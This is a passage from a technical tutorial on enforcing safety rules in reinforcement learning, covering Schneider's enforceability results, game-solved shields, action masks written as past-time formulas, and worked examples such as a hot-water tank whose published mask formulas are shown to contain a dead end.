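Schneider asked which rules a mechanism can enforce if it only monitors a program as it runs and stops it before a violation. He derived three conditions. The mechanism observes only one execution, so whether an execution is allowed can't depend on other executions. The mechanism can't predict later steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so it must prevent a violation even if later steps could correct it. It must also reject a forbidden execution after finitely many steps. Only safety properties meet all three conditions.

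Liveness rules have no bad prefixes, so a monitor never has a reason to stop the program. In Schneider's example from commerce, a monitor can prevent a seller who has been paid from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop.

Adding a deadline turns a requirement that something eventually happen into a safety rule, but the monitor then needs memory to count steps. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, Goodall and Belardinelli require the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Their automaton for this rule has 31 states, most of which only count steps. It needs just one countdown, started at the oldest pickup, because surfacing satisfies the requirement for every diver on board. The number of states grows in proportion to the deadline, so a limit of 1,000 steps would need roughly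 1,000 states, though a ten-bit binary counter could hold the same information.

Schneider noted that blocking can't enforce every deadline. Stopping a program can enforce a limit on how many execution steps anyone waits for a resource, but not a limit in seconds, because the clock keeps running. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) formalizes this by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. The rule "no login for three time units after a failure" is enforceable, since only a login can break it. The rule "deliver within three time units of a request" is not enforceable, even though it is a safety property, because a clock tick can break it and no mechanism can block a tick. For rules given as finite automata, an algorithm can decide whether blocking is enough. This problem is PSPACE-complete,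 so it can be solved with polynomial memory but may take exponential time.

The diver rule has the same weakness. In a simulator, somebody can end the episode before step 30. Nobody can stop time on a real submarine, so a blocker must start forbidding every action except ascending while enough steps remain to reach the surface. This requires knowing how long the ascent takes, which the formula doesn't specify.

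Schneider also assumed that the monitored program can't change the monitor's memory and that the monitor sees every relevant event.

### Rules outside LTL and rules about several traces

Some rules have small automata but can't be written in LTL. Suppose a push button switches a lamp on and off, the lamp starts off, and the agent may enter a room only while the lamp is on. If the labels record button presses but not the lamp, the monitor has to track whether the number of presses so far is odd. An automaton can do this with two states, switching between them at each press. Neither LTL nor past-time formulas can express this, because they can count up to a fixed number but can't count in repeating cycles. Automata built from LTL safety formulas are "counter-free", which means that repeating the same input never takes them round a cycle of different states. A monitor based directly on automata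 therefore covers a larger class of rules, which Goodall and Belardinelli call regular safety properties. If the proposition "lamp on" is added to the labels, LTL can express the rule as G(enter → lamp on).

Other rules cannot be monitored with any fixed amount of memory. In Schneider's example, a variable must at every step equal the sum of all its earlier values. This is a safety property, but the sum can grow without limit. He saw no sign that security rules in real systems need unlimited storage.

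Rules about information flow raise a different problem because they compare traces. Such rules are called hyperproperties. Suppose the clinic assistant's replies to outsiders must not reveal whether a patient has a certain illness. In one trace, the patient is ill and the assistant offers an appointment on Tuesday. This reveals the illness if the assistant offers Tuesday only to patients who are ill, but not if it offers Tuesday to everyone. A monitor that reads only this trace cannot distinguish the two cases, however much memory it has.

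Blocking can even cause such a violation. If a system satisfies an ordinary safety rule, it still does after a blocker removes some of its traces. But if the assistant offers every patient either Tuesday or Wednesday at random, and a blocker removes Wednesday only for ill patients, then an offer of Wednesday reveals that the patient is healthy.

Schneider observes that the usual solution is to enforce a stricter rule that can be checked on each trace separately and that rules out the leak. One of his examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. Enforcing this rule takes an automaton with only two states, but it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file.

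## Shields that block actions which could lead to a later violation

A blocker that relies on a monitor alone can refuse an action that would complete a bad prefix at the next step, but by then every available action may complete one. Suppose the car in the earlier cliff example is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At 39 metres from the edge, braking can no longer stop it in time, and the car is in a dead end, where every available action breaks the rule now or makes a later violation unavoidable. A useful blocker must make the car start braking at least 40 metres from the edge.

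A shield plans ahead for this. Alshiekh and colleagues compute it before training starts, from the rule's monitor and an abstraction of the environment.

### A game against the environment

The abstraction is a coarse model of everything the environment could do that is relevant to the rule. For the car, it would include speed, distance and braking power, but not fuel consumption or the passengers' comfort. Formally, it is an automaton that reads labels and actions, has some states marked as safe, and contains no probabilities or rewards. The abstraction is valid if every trace the real environment can produce keeps the automaton in its safe states. It may allow behavior that the real environment never produces, and it can be finite even if the environment has infinitely many states.

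The algorithm has four steps:

1. Pair each monitor state with each abstraction state. The pairs are the positions of a game. At each turn the environment picks a label, the agent picks an action, and both automata move accordingly.
2. Mark a position as lost if the monitor has recorded a violation. If the abstraction has left its safe states, count the position as won, because the shield only has to work in environments that the abstraction describes.
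3. Remove the lost positions. Then remove every position in which the environment can pick a label that leaves the agent no action leading to a remaining position. Repeat this until a round removes nothing.
4. The positions that remain are the winning region, W. In each of them, permit exactly those actions that lead to another position in W.

If W₀ is the set of positions not marked as lost, and δ(g, l, a) is the position that follows g after label l and action a, then each round computes

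Wᵢ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wᵢ : for every label l there is an action a with δ(g, l, a) ∈ Wᵢ}.

Every round except the last removes at least one position, so the loop must end. If it removes the starting position, no shield exists for this rule and abstraction.

In the game, the environment is an opponent that always makes the worst possible move for the agent. In the earlier example with a bomb cell, this opponent can make "leave" fail every time, so the agent loses from every position on the bomb. The shield therefore keeps the agent off that cell, even though an agent that tried to leave at once would break the rule on only one visit in a hundred. Shields that instead limit the probability of a violation can allow such a risk.

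### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and when it is closed, nothing does. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The rule in LTL is:

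G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The labels only distinguish levels below 1, from 1 to 99, and above 99, so the shield has to keep the level between 1 and 99.

With the valve open, the level rises by between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2 litres per second. With it closed, the level falls by at most 1 litre per second. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which can add 3 × 2 = 6 litres, so the level must be at most 99 − 6 = 93 litres when the valve opens. Closing it commits the controller to three seconds without inflow, which can remove 3 litres, so the level must be at least 1 + 3 = 4 litres when the valve closes.

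The game produces the same thresholds without anybody having to think of this calculation. In whole litres, it goes as follows.

- **Round 1.** A valve that has been open for one or two seconds has to stay open. At 98 or 99 litres the tank could then rise above 99, so the algorithm removes these positions. It also removes level 1 for a valve that has been closed for one or two seconds.
- **Round 2.** A valve that has been open for one second at 96 or 97 litres could be at 98 or 99 a second later, and round 1 removed those positions. The algorithm therefore removes 96 and 97 as well. For a valve that has been closed for one second, it removes level 2.
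- **Round 3.** There is nothing left to remove.

The winning region contains these levels:

| Valve | Held for 1 second | Held for 2 seconds | Held for 3 seconds or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 to 95 | 1 to 97 | 1 to 99 |
| Closed | 3 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 1 to 99 |

Opening a closed valve leads to the "open, 1 second" cell with up to 2 more litres, so the shield permits it only when the level is at most 95 − 2 = 93. Closing an open valve leads to "closed, 1 second" with up to 1 litre less, so the level must be at least 3 + 1 = 4. The shield forces the valve to open if it has been closed for three seconds and the level is 1, and to close if it has been open for three seconds and the level is 98 or 99.

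Alshiekh and colleagues built a game for the tank with 602 states, merging all violations into one error state and all departures from the abstraction into one "paradise" state. The other 600 are probably 100 levels times six valve situations. The researchers report that all but a few states are winning. In the whole-litre version above, the algorithm removes only nine states.

A smaller tank can make the rule impossible to enforce. A shield exists for a tank that holds 8 litres but not for one that holds 7, where the level must stay between 1 and 6. If the valve of the 7-litre tank has been closed for three seconds and the level is 1, opening it could add 6 litres and overflow the tank, while keeping it closed could empty it. The algorithm removes this position, which makes level 2 with a closed valve unsafe too, and it keeps removing positions until none are left.

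The abstraction of the 100-litre tank doesn't include the heater, whose energy use depends on the water level in a way the designers don't know. The learner has to find out by trial and error which water levels use the least energy. The shield blocks only actions that could lead to the tank overflowing or running dry.

### Before the agent's choice or after it

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield is an action mask, computed by solving the game, that gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses, passing a safe action on to the environment and replacing an unsafe one.

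A preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a post-posed shield works with any algorithm, but that its corrections can bias what the agent learns. A post-posed shield can also protect a trained agent whose policy is fixed.

The agent may rate the replacement action poorly. To reduce this problem, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of several actions. The shield executes the first safe one and picks its own only if all of them are unsafe. If the ranking contains every action, the shield executes the agent's highest-ranked safe action, as would happen with a preemptive shield.

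Pranger and Könighofer use "pre-shield" and "post-shield" for the two placements. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same words for a different distinction. In that paper, pre-shielding adds the shield before learning starts, and post-shielding adds it only after training. In the paper's experiments, adding the shield before learning gave better results. An agent trained without a shield may learn to rely on actions that the shield later replaces, and it has never learned what to do after a replacement.

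### What to record for a corrected action

Suppose the tank's controller proposes opening the valve at 95 litres, and a post-posed shield keeps it closed. The learner can use the resulting reward to update its estimate for "stay closed", but it also has to decide what to record for "open". Alshiekh and colleagues offer two options:

- Record a penalty. The agent then learns that opening at 95 litres is bad without ever causing an overflow.
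- Record the reward that the replacement earned. The agent then learns that proposing "open" at 95 litres has the same result as proposing "stay closed", which is true as long as the shield is there.

In principle, a penalty for triggering the shield doesn't change which safe policy is best, since a policy that never triggers the shield never incurs the penalty. Training results are mixed. In one of the grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agents that received penalties settled on a suboptimal path, and the only agent to find the best path received no penalties and ranked three actions. But *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a reward of −100 for each blocked action improved learning in a game of Snake against an opponent.

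Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) support the second option with a theorem about safety filters in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. These filters replace unsafe actions, as a post-posed shield does, but work directly on the original environment, which is often continuous, instead of on an abstraction. They consider a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. The agent receives the reward of the action that the filter executes. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best return in this filtered environment is also within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve, provided the same filter stays on.

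With a perfect filter, the best return an agent can get equals the best return of any safe policy. The filter doesn't change safe actions, so every safe policy is still available and gets the same return as before. Any other policy behaves like some safe policy once the filter has corrected it. In tests on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of agents trained without a filter.

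### Why the shield has to stay

Neither way of recording rewards makes it safe to remove the shield after training. If an unsafe action earned the reward of the safe action that replaced it, the agent has no reason to prefer the safe one. If unsafe actions earned penalties, the agent will probably propose fewer of them, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy is not guaranteed to avoid them.

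Training with a preemptive shield can leave an agent even less prepared to act without the shield, because the agent never tries the blocked actions and so learns nothing about them. Suppose the tank's reward is minus the energy used, and all the agent's estimates start at 0. After training, every action it has tried has a negative estimate, while actions the shield always blocked are still at 0. If someone removes the shield, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will pick one of the blocked actions.

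### What the proofs guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct. The game starts in the winning region, and from every position there, at least one action keeps the game in the region whatever the environment does next. The shield permits only such actions, so the agent never leaves the region, never breaks the rule, and always has a permitted action. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent learns or how well, so it holds throughout training, including the first random steps.

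They also prove minimal interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, taking that action would create a positive probability of a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. They prove this by constructing an environment in which every move that the abstraction allows has a positive probability.

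A shield's interference is minimal only relative to the abstraction it is built from. Suppose the real tank's inflow never exceeds 1 litre per second, but the designers only know that it is at most 2. Opening the valve would be safe up to 99 − 3 = 96 litres, but the shield still blocks it above 93. A coarse abstraction makes the shield block some safe actions, so the agent learns the best policy that the shield allows, which may be worse than the best safe policy.

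An abstraction that leaves out something the environment can do is more dangerous. If the designers wrongly assume a maximum inflow of 1.5 litres per second, the shield lets the agent open the valve at any level up to 99 − 4.5 = 94.5 litres. An agent that opens it at 94 litres can reach 100 and break the rule, even though the shield worked as designed. The algorithm counts any departure from the abstraction as a win for the agent, so the proof doesn't cover what happens after the environment does something the abstraction excludes.

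In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when an assumption fails. In their first test, an agent controls a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water is high and must be off after methane appears, because running it then could cause an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. An agent with an ordinary shield built on this assumption followed the rules in every training episode, but its success rate was zero in the test environment, where high water and methane sometimes coincided.

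One proposed adaptive shield checks its own assumptions as it runs. When it detects that an assumption has been violated, it pauses the agent and weakens the assumption enough to fit what has happened. If no winning strategy exists under the weaker assumption, it weakens the rule as well. It then computes a new shield. The adaptive shield had a success rate of 100% in both environments, and its average reward in the test was −765, compared with −747 for the ordinary shield.

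However, "success" here means following the repaired rule, which requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. The software chose this way to resolve the conflict. It seems sensible, but a mine with workers below the water line might need a different one. In the second test, on the game Seaquest, the essential rule stayed intact, but oxygen started to run out twice as fast below a certain level. The ordinary shield failed in every episode. The adaptive shield never let the submarine run out of oxygen, because it allowed the submarine to leave some divers behind.

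### When learning still converges

Pairing an MDP with a shield gives another MDP, just as pairing it with a monitor does. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore also converges with a shield, as long as two conditions hold.

First, the agent has to observe the shield's state, for the same reason it has to observe a monitor's memory. Alshiekh and colleagues allow an exception if the current label already determines the shield's state. The exception doesn't apply to the water tank, because the water level alone doesn't show how long the valve has been in its current setting.

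Second, the shield's rule for replacing actions must stay the same throughout training. When all the actions in the agent's ranking are unsafe, a post-posed shield has to pick the replacement from a fixed probability distribution, which may depend on the state and the ranking but not on time. Pranger and Könighofer let users choose how to replace an action, for example by always braking or by taking the safe action that the learner currently values most. Always braking satisfies the condition, but the most valued action changes as the learner's estimates change, so the proof covers that option only if one treats the agent as having submitted a complete ranking.

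Convergence says nothing about speed, and a large abstraction can slow learning down because it gives the shield many states.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on five small tasks:

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid with bombs | No crashes, and no more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 seconds | Only unshielded agents had negative rewards, and shielded ones tended to learn faster |
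| 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes into walls or the opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only a shielded agent found the best path |
| Driving round a block | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds | The shielded car never crashed, and the unshielded one was still crashing at the end |
| Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not with plenty of oxygen and no divers | not reported | Scores were about the same, with no violations under the shield |
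| Water tank | The rule above | under 1 second | All agents found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner |

Shielded agents learned faster in these experiments, despite the worry that a shield would slow learning down. One reason is that an agent can update several estimates at once when the shield corrects it. With three ranked actions, agents in the grid worlds made up to four updates in a single step. On the 9 × 9 grid, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward.

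The tasks were easy for the shield, though. The grid-world abstractions were exact, and in Seaquest the shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. A real submarine would need sensors to measure these, and the proof would depend on their accuracy.

### Rules that change while the agent is running

A robot exploring an unknown building discovers obstacles, and each one adds a rule. Computing a new shield from scratch every time can be too slow. Computing a shield in advance for every combination of rules is infeasible, because 400 cells that may or may not contain an obstacle give 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations.

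Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, compute a shield for each rule in advance and combine the relevant shields at run time. They first permit only the actions that all the relevant shields permit. This can leave the robot with no permitted action in some states, so they then remove these dead ends with the same loop that solves the game. The loop runs faster than it would from scratch because the individual shields have already excluded many actions.

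The second step is necessary because rules that are easy to follow separately may conflict. In the 7-litre tank, a controller can prevent the tank from running dry by always leaving the valve open, or prevent an overflow by always leaving it closed, but no controller can prevent both. Monitors that can always stop a program don't have this problem, but an agent in a physical environment often can't stop.

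A robot may also see an obstacle too late to turn. Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the visible area as an obstacle, so the robot never enters a state from which it couldn't stay within the area it has seen. If the robot has no safe strategy within its next view from its current position, it keeps using the old shield until a new one can take over. They prove that this method keeps the robot safe and always leaves it at least one action, provided the obstacles don't move.

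The tests used a simulated wheeled robot, with 70 random navigation problems at each of three grid resolutions. Preparation took about three minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 minutes for the finest. Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing it from scratch. That may still be too slow for a real robot, since the model moves in steps of 0.1 seconds. The robot also sometimes got stuck. The proof doesn't rule this out, because standing still forever doesn't violate a safety rule.

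### Checking that a safe action always exists

Solving the game guarantees that the agent always has a permitted action, but the algorithm of Alshiekh and colleagues needs finitely many states and actions, whereas a robot's speed and steering angle are continuous. Robot designers often write rules by hand and have a solver search at each step for an action that satisfies all of them, but such an action may not exist.

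Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check before deployment whether a rule is realizable, meaning that the agent has a response that keeps the rule whatever the environment does. In general, no algorithm can decide this for temporal logic with real numbers when formulas can refer to earlier values without limit. Kim and colleagues identify a class of rules for which the check is possible. In these rules, the current state and action fully determine the next values that matter, so the rule can be stated without referring to earlier values.

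The test case is a robot that has to reach a target among unknown obstacles, using a lidar that measures distances in 23 directions. One set of rules prevents collisions and depends only on the current readings. On its own, this set made the robot dither in front of obstacles, so the shield also has a rule with memory, which forbids the robot from repeating an action it took in the same place within the last few steps. To compare places and actions, the shield rounds them to the cells of a grid.

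The memory rule can block too much. The table shows in how many of 500 test episodes the robot ran into a situation with no permitted action:

| Steps remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The configuration with 100 steps and 30 cells passed all 500 episodes but failed the realizability check. A memory of 100 steps has room for all 30 action cells, so a robot that kept returning to the same place could use up every action there. This may be too rare to show up in testing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the check may also be too strict, because it counts situations the shielded robot could never reach.

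With a configuration that passed the check, the shield eliminated collisions for four agents that had collided in 1% to 4% of runs, and their success rates rose slightly. The hardest test was an agent without access to the lidar, which collided in 78% of runs:

| Shield on the agent without lidar | Target reached | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 78% |
| Collision rules | 40% | 0% |
| Collision rules and memory rule | 47% | 1% |
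| The same, choosing the safe action closest to the agent's own | 69% | 1% |

The choice of replacement made a large difference here because the shield corrected the agent so often. The remaining 1% of collisions happened because obstacles could lie between the lidar's beams. The check had shown that some action always satisfies the rules, but the rules concern the lidar readings, which didn't cover everything the robot could hit.

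### A toolchain for standard environments

Pranger and Könighofer say that shields are not widely used in reinforcement learning because of the work involved. Most researchers train agents in Python through Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and environments. Tempest, a program that computes shields, ran from the command line, and users had to write their own code to connect it to their agents. They also had to describe the environment in PRISM, a modelling language few of them knew.

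The 2026 toolchain addresses both problems. The TempestPy library computes the shield from Python and wraps it around a Gymnasium environment, either as a mask or as a filter that replaces actions. It calculates the risk of each action in each state, which is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is at or below a threshold the user sets. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones, so the agent always has an action but may break the rule. With a threshold of zero and other actors treated as opponents, this amounts to the shield from the safety game.

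The second component, MiniGridSafe, is a collection of grid worlds with slippery floors and moving adversaries. It generates the PRISM model automatically from the environment, so users don't have to check that the model matches the environment.

In one demonstration, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent didn't learn to avoid the adversary, and its reward stayed low. In a second demonstration, the agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, while shielded agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% rarely fell in. Each result is an average over five training runs.

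Outside these grid worlds, users still have to write the model themselves. TempestPy also lists every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace the list with a more compact symbolic representation and to generate models automatically for robotics simulators.

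## Masks written as conditions on the past

Pure-past action masking, which Varricchione and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, is lighter than shielding because it doesn't require building an abstraction or solving a game. The designer gives each action a past-time formula, and the agent may take the action exactly when the formula is true of the history so far. For the clinic assistant, the formula for *read* would be ¬logout S login. Every other action could have the formula "true", so it would never be blocked.

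### One step of the loop

A mask consists of a set of propositions and a formula φₐ for each action a. For the party robot, a poster by Varricchione and colleagues gives this formula for serving a drink to a guest:

φ(serve drink) = ¬(once served_drink) ∧ (¬minor ∨ ¬holding_alcohol)

It is true if this guest hasn't had a drink yet and either the guest is an adult or the drink contains no alcohol. Suppose the robot has just moved next to a child who has had nothing to drink, and it is holding a beer. One step then goes as follows:

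1. The environment is in a new situation as a result of the robot's last move.
2. The agent's sensors turn this situation into the state s, which includes the robot's position and what it is holding. The mask's sensors turn the same situation into the propositions that are true now, here *minor* and *holding_alcohol*.
3. The mask updates the truth values of all its subformulas from these propositions and the values stored at the previous step. The formula for serving a drink comes out false.
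4. The mask removes "serve drink" from the actions available in s and passes the remaining list to the agent.
5. The agent picks an action from the list, the environment carries it out, and the agent receives the ordinary reward.

The mask works in the same way during training and afterwards. Unlike a shield, it never considers what could happen after the action.

### The best policy that obeys the mask

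Varricchione and colleagues prove that the agent can still learn the best policy among those that obey the mask. Such a policy could depend on the entire history, but the theorem shows that one of the best depends only on the pair (s, v), where v is the set of the mask's subformulas that are currently true.

Suppose two histories end in the same pair. The same actions are available after both, because v determines which of the formulas φₐ are true. Each action has the same reward after both, since the mask doesn't change rewards. Each action also leads to the next pair with the same probabilities, because v contains the mask's current propositions and every stored value that the update needs. The possible futures and their probabilities are therefore the same after both histories, so a policy that is best after one is also best after the other.

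The problem reduces to an ordinary MDP whose states are the pairs (s, v). The actions available in (s, v) are A(s) ∩ {a : φₐ ∈ v}, where A(s) contains the actions that are physically possible in s. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore find the best policy if it can handle a changing list of actions, as with a preemptive shield.

Q-learning needs a small modification for this. It keeps an estimate Q of the return for each state and action, and after each step it moves the estimate towards

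r + γ max Q((s′, v′), a′),

where the maximum has to range only over actions a′ that the mask permits in (s′, v′). *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of methods with safety guarantees, describes this restriction for deep Q-networks. Suppose every step costs 2 units of energy, γ is 0.9 and all estimates start at 0. The true value of every state is then −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. The agent never tries a masked action, so its estimate stays at 0. If the maximum included that action, the target for the previous step would be −2 + 0.9 × 0 = −2, and the agent would be drawn towards states where the mask blocks something.

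Masking may also make learning easier, because the agent has fewer actions to try. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) say in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* that when the valid actions depend on the state, masking consistently outperforms penalties for invalid ones.

The theorem compares the learned policy only with other policies that obey the same mask. If a designer writes formulas that forbid half of all safe behaviour, the agent will learn the best policy in the other half, and the theorem will still hold. It therefore doesn't show whether the formulas are stricter than the safety goal requires. For a shield, the proof of minimal interference shows that it restricts the agent no more than the safety goal requires, relative to the abstraction.

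### Facts the agent cannot see

The party robot can't distinguish children from adults and doesn't remember whom it has served. The mask can still use this information, because it only has to evaluate its own formulas and can have its own sensors for that. *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, a 2023 forerunner of the method by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, gives the example of a commercial face-recognition service that estimates guests' ages. The paper adds that nobody has to specify how the mask's propositions relate to the agent's features, since both describe the same environment. One team can therefore write the safety rules while another designs the agent.

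For the theorem to apply, however, the learner must receive v along with s. The propositions in the formulas are also subformulas, so v includes whether a guest is a minor. The robot's learning algorithm needs this information from the mask, though the robot doesn't need a camera that recognizes children. Without v, the mask still blocks every forbidden action, but the agent may get less reward than it could, like the earlier agent that couldn't tell whether walking to the records room was worthwhile.

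The proof also assumes that the current state, the mask's current propositions and the action determine the probabilities of the next state and propositions, which isn't always true. Suppose the clinic's computer withdraws each authorization exactly ten steps after granting it, the walk to the records room takes three steps, and the mask gets the proposition *authorized* directly from the computer. If the clinic granted the authorization two steps ago, the assistant should set off. If it did so eight steps ago, the authorization will expire on the way. The learner can't tell these cases apart, because neither s nor v includes the time of the grant. The mask remains reliable, because it checks the authorization when the assistant tries to read. But the best policy would have to count the steps since the grant, which a policy that depends only on (s, v) can't do.

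If the mask itself receives unreliable values for its propositions, the agent may break the rule too. Varricchione and colleagues leave this case to future work and suggest building on methods that evaluate temporal formulas on incomplete traces.

### Reproducing a shield

Varricchione and colleagues also prove that for every shield computed from an LTL safety rule, there is a mask that permits exactly the same actions. The mask must have the same information as the shield, namely the shield's current observation, the agent's past actions and the current state of the abstraction.

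The proof turns the shield's table of permitted actions into formulas, one for each action. Each formula lists the combinations of abstraction state and observation in which the shield permits the action whatever the rule's monitor has recorded. In other combinations, permission depends on the monitor's state, so the formula adds a condition that is true exactly when the history has led the monitor to a state in which the shield permits the action. Such a condition always exists in past-time logic, because monitors built from LTL safety formulas are counter-free. The proof takes this last step from Lenore Zuck's 1986 dissertation on past temporal logic.

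This construction can't replace computing a shield, because it derives its formulas from the finished table, and producing that table requires solving the game. The mask also takes the state of the abstraction as an input, so the abstraction has to keep running alongside the agent.

Without a shield to copy, the mask's designer has to predict the consequences of each action. The car in the cliff example needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v, and coasting for one second uses up another v metres. A mask that decides once per second should therefore permit coasting only if the distance to the edge is at least v²/10 + v. At 20 metres per second, this is 60 metres. The shield algorithm would find this limit from a model of the car, as precisely as the model allows, but the mask's designer has to calculate it. Past-time operators don't help, because they only give the mask memory, and the formula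 depends only on the current speed and distance.

Enforcing the clinic rule requires no prediction, because only a reading can break it, the assistant can always decline to read, and declining never makes a later violation unavoidable. Masks work best for permission rules like this one. Varricchione and colleagues similarly recommend masks when the rule translates directly into conditions on actions or when no abstraction is available, and shields when the rule constrains how the system may develop.

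The equivalence also makes it harder to compare the efficiency of masks and shields. Varricchione and colleagues describe their method as an exponential improvement over shields, but this assumes masks and LTL rules of equal length. In 2023 slides, Natasha Alechina, one of the method's developers, acknowledges that the formulas equivalent to a shield can be very large.

In the worst case, a mask written as a condition on the past must be exponentially longer than the LTL rule it enforces. A mask with n subformulas can distinguish at most 2ⁿ situations. If an LTL rule of length 10 needed a monitor with 2¹⁰²⁴ states, a mask that made the same distinctions would need at least 1,024 subformulas. This would cancel the exponential saving, and the learner would face as many combinations as before. The saving remains when the designer can state the rule as a short condition on the past, as with the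 clinic rule.

### A dead end in the water-tank mask

The hot-water tank is a good test, because its rule requires foresight and the shield's solution is known. Varricchione and colleagues give these formulas for the two actions, with *open* and *closed* as propositions about the valve's current setting:

φ(open) = level ≤ 93 ∧ (closed → ⊖closed ∧ ⊖⊖closed)

φ(close) = level ≥ 4 ∧ (open → ⊖open ∧ ⊖⊖open)

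The shield enforces the limits of 93 and 4 litres when the agent switches the valve. According to Varricchione and colleagues, these limits follow from "analyzing the scenario", so here the designers worked them out themselves instead of leaving that to the shield. The agent has only the two actions, and choosing the current setting again changes nothing, so "open" also keeps an open valve open.

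This double role causes a problem that the paper doesn't mention but that follows from its printed formulas. Suppose the valve has been closed for three seconds and the tank holds 93 litres. Both conditions for "open" are true, and the agent opens the valve. If 2 litres flow in and none flow out, the level is 95 litres a second later. The formula for "open" is now false because the level is above 93. The formula for "close" is also false because the valve has been open for only one second, so the agent has no permitted action.

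If the level is measured in whole litres, opening the valve at any level from 90 to 93 can lead to such a dead end. From 90 litres, for example, the level can reach 92 after one second and 94 after two, when the valve still has to stay open for another second. Closing the valve at 4 or 5 litres can lead to the same problem at the bottom of the tank.

The shield treats switching the valve and keeping its setting differently:

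| Valve | Level | Printed formulas permit | Shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for 1 second | 95 | nothing | keeping it open |
| Open for 3 seconds | 95 | closing it | either |
| Closed for 1 second | 3 | nothing | keeping it closed |
| Closed for 3 seconds | 3 | opening it | either |

The second and fourth rows show a milder defect. Even when the agent avoids the dead ends, the formulas make it close the valve above 93 litres and open it below 4. From a normal starting level, the tank stays between 3 and 95 litres, although the rule allows 1 to 99. If heating were cheapest at 97 litres, the agent would never learn this.

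Separate limits for switching and for keeping the setting solve both problems:

φ(open) = (closed ∧ ⊖closed ∧ ⊖⊖closed ∧ level ≤ 93) ∨ (open ∧ level ≤ 97)

φ(close) = (open ∧ ⊖open ∧ ⊖⊖open ∧ level ≥ 4) ∨ (closed ∧ level ≥ 2)

The new limit of 97 litres leaves room for one more second of inflow, and the limit of 2 litres leaves room for one more second of outflow. If the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, the level is at most 95 after one second and 97 after two, so the mask permits keeping the valve open both times. After three seconds the level is at most 99, and the agent can close the valve. Similarly, if the agent closes the valve at 4 litres, the level is at least 3, 2 and 1 litres after one, two and three seconds, and the agent can then open the valve. At every level the agent can reach, the repaired mask permits the same actions as the shield.

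At the first step of an episode, ⊖closed is false, so the mask treats a closed valve as if somebody had closed it one second earlier. The tank therefore has to start with at least 3 litres if the valve is closed and at most 95 litres if it is open.

The dead end doesn't contradict the theorems, because Varricchione and colleagues assume that at least one action is available after every possible history, and the printed tank formulas don't meet this assumption. They also differ from the formulas that the equivalence proof would build from the shield. The paper reports no training results for the tank, on the grounds that mask and shield constrain the agent in the same way. The version of the tank in its published code may avoid the problem, for example by applying the limits only when the valve changes setting.

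Still, a designer can easily miss this kind of error, since each formula looks sensible on its own. Somebody has to check separately that a mask always leaves the agent an action, whereas a shield always does. For the tank, a program could quickly go through 100 levels and six valve situations, but it would need a model of the possible inflow and outflow, and masks were supposed to make such models unnecessary.

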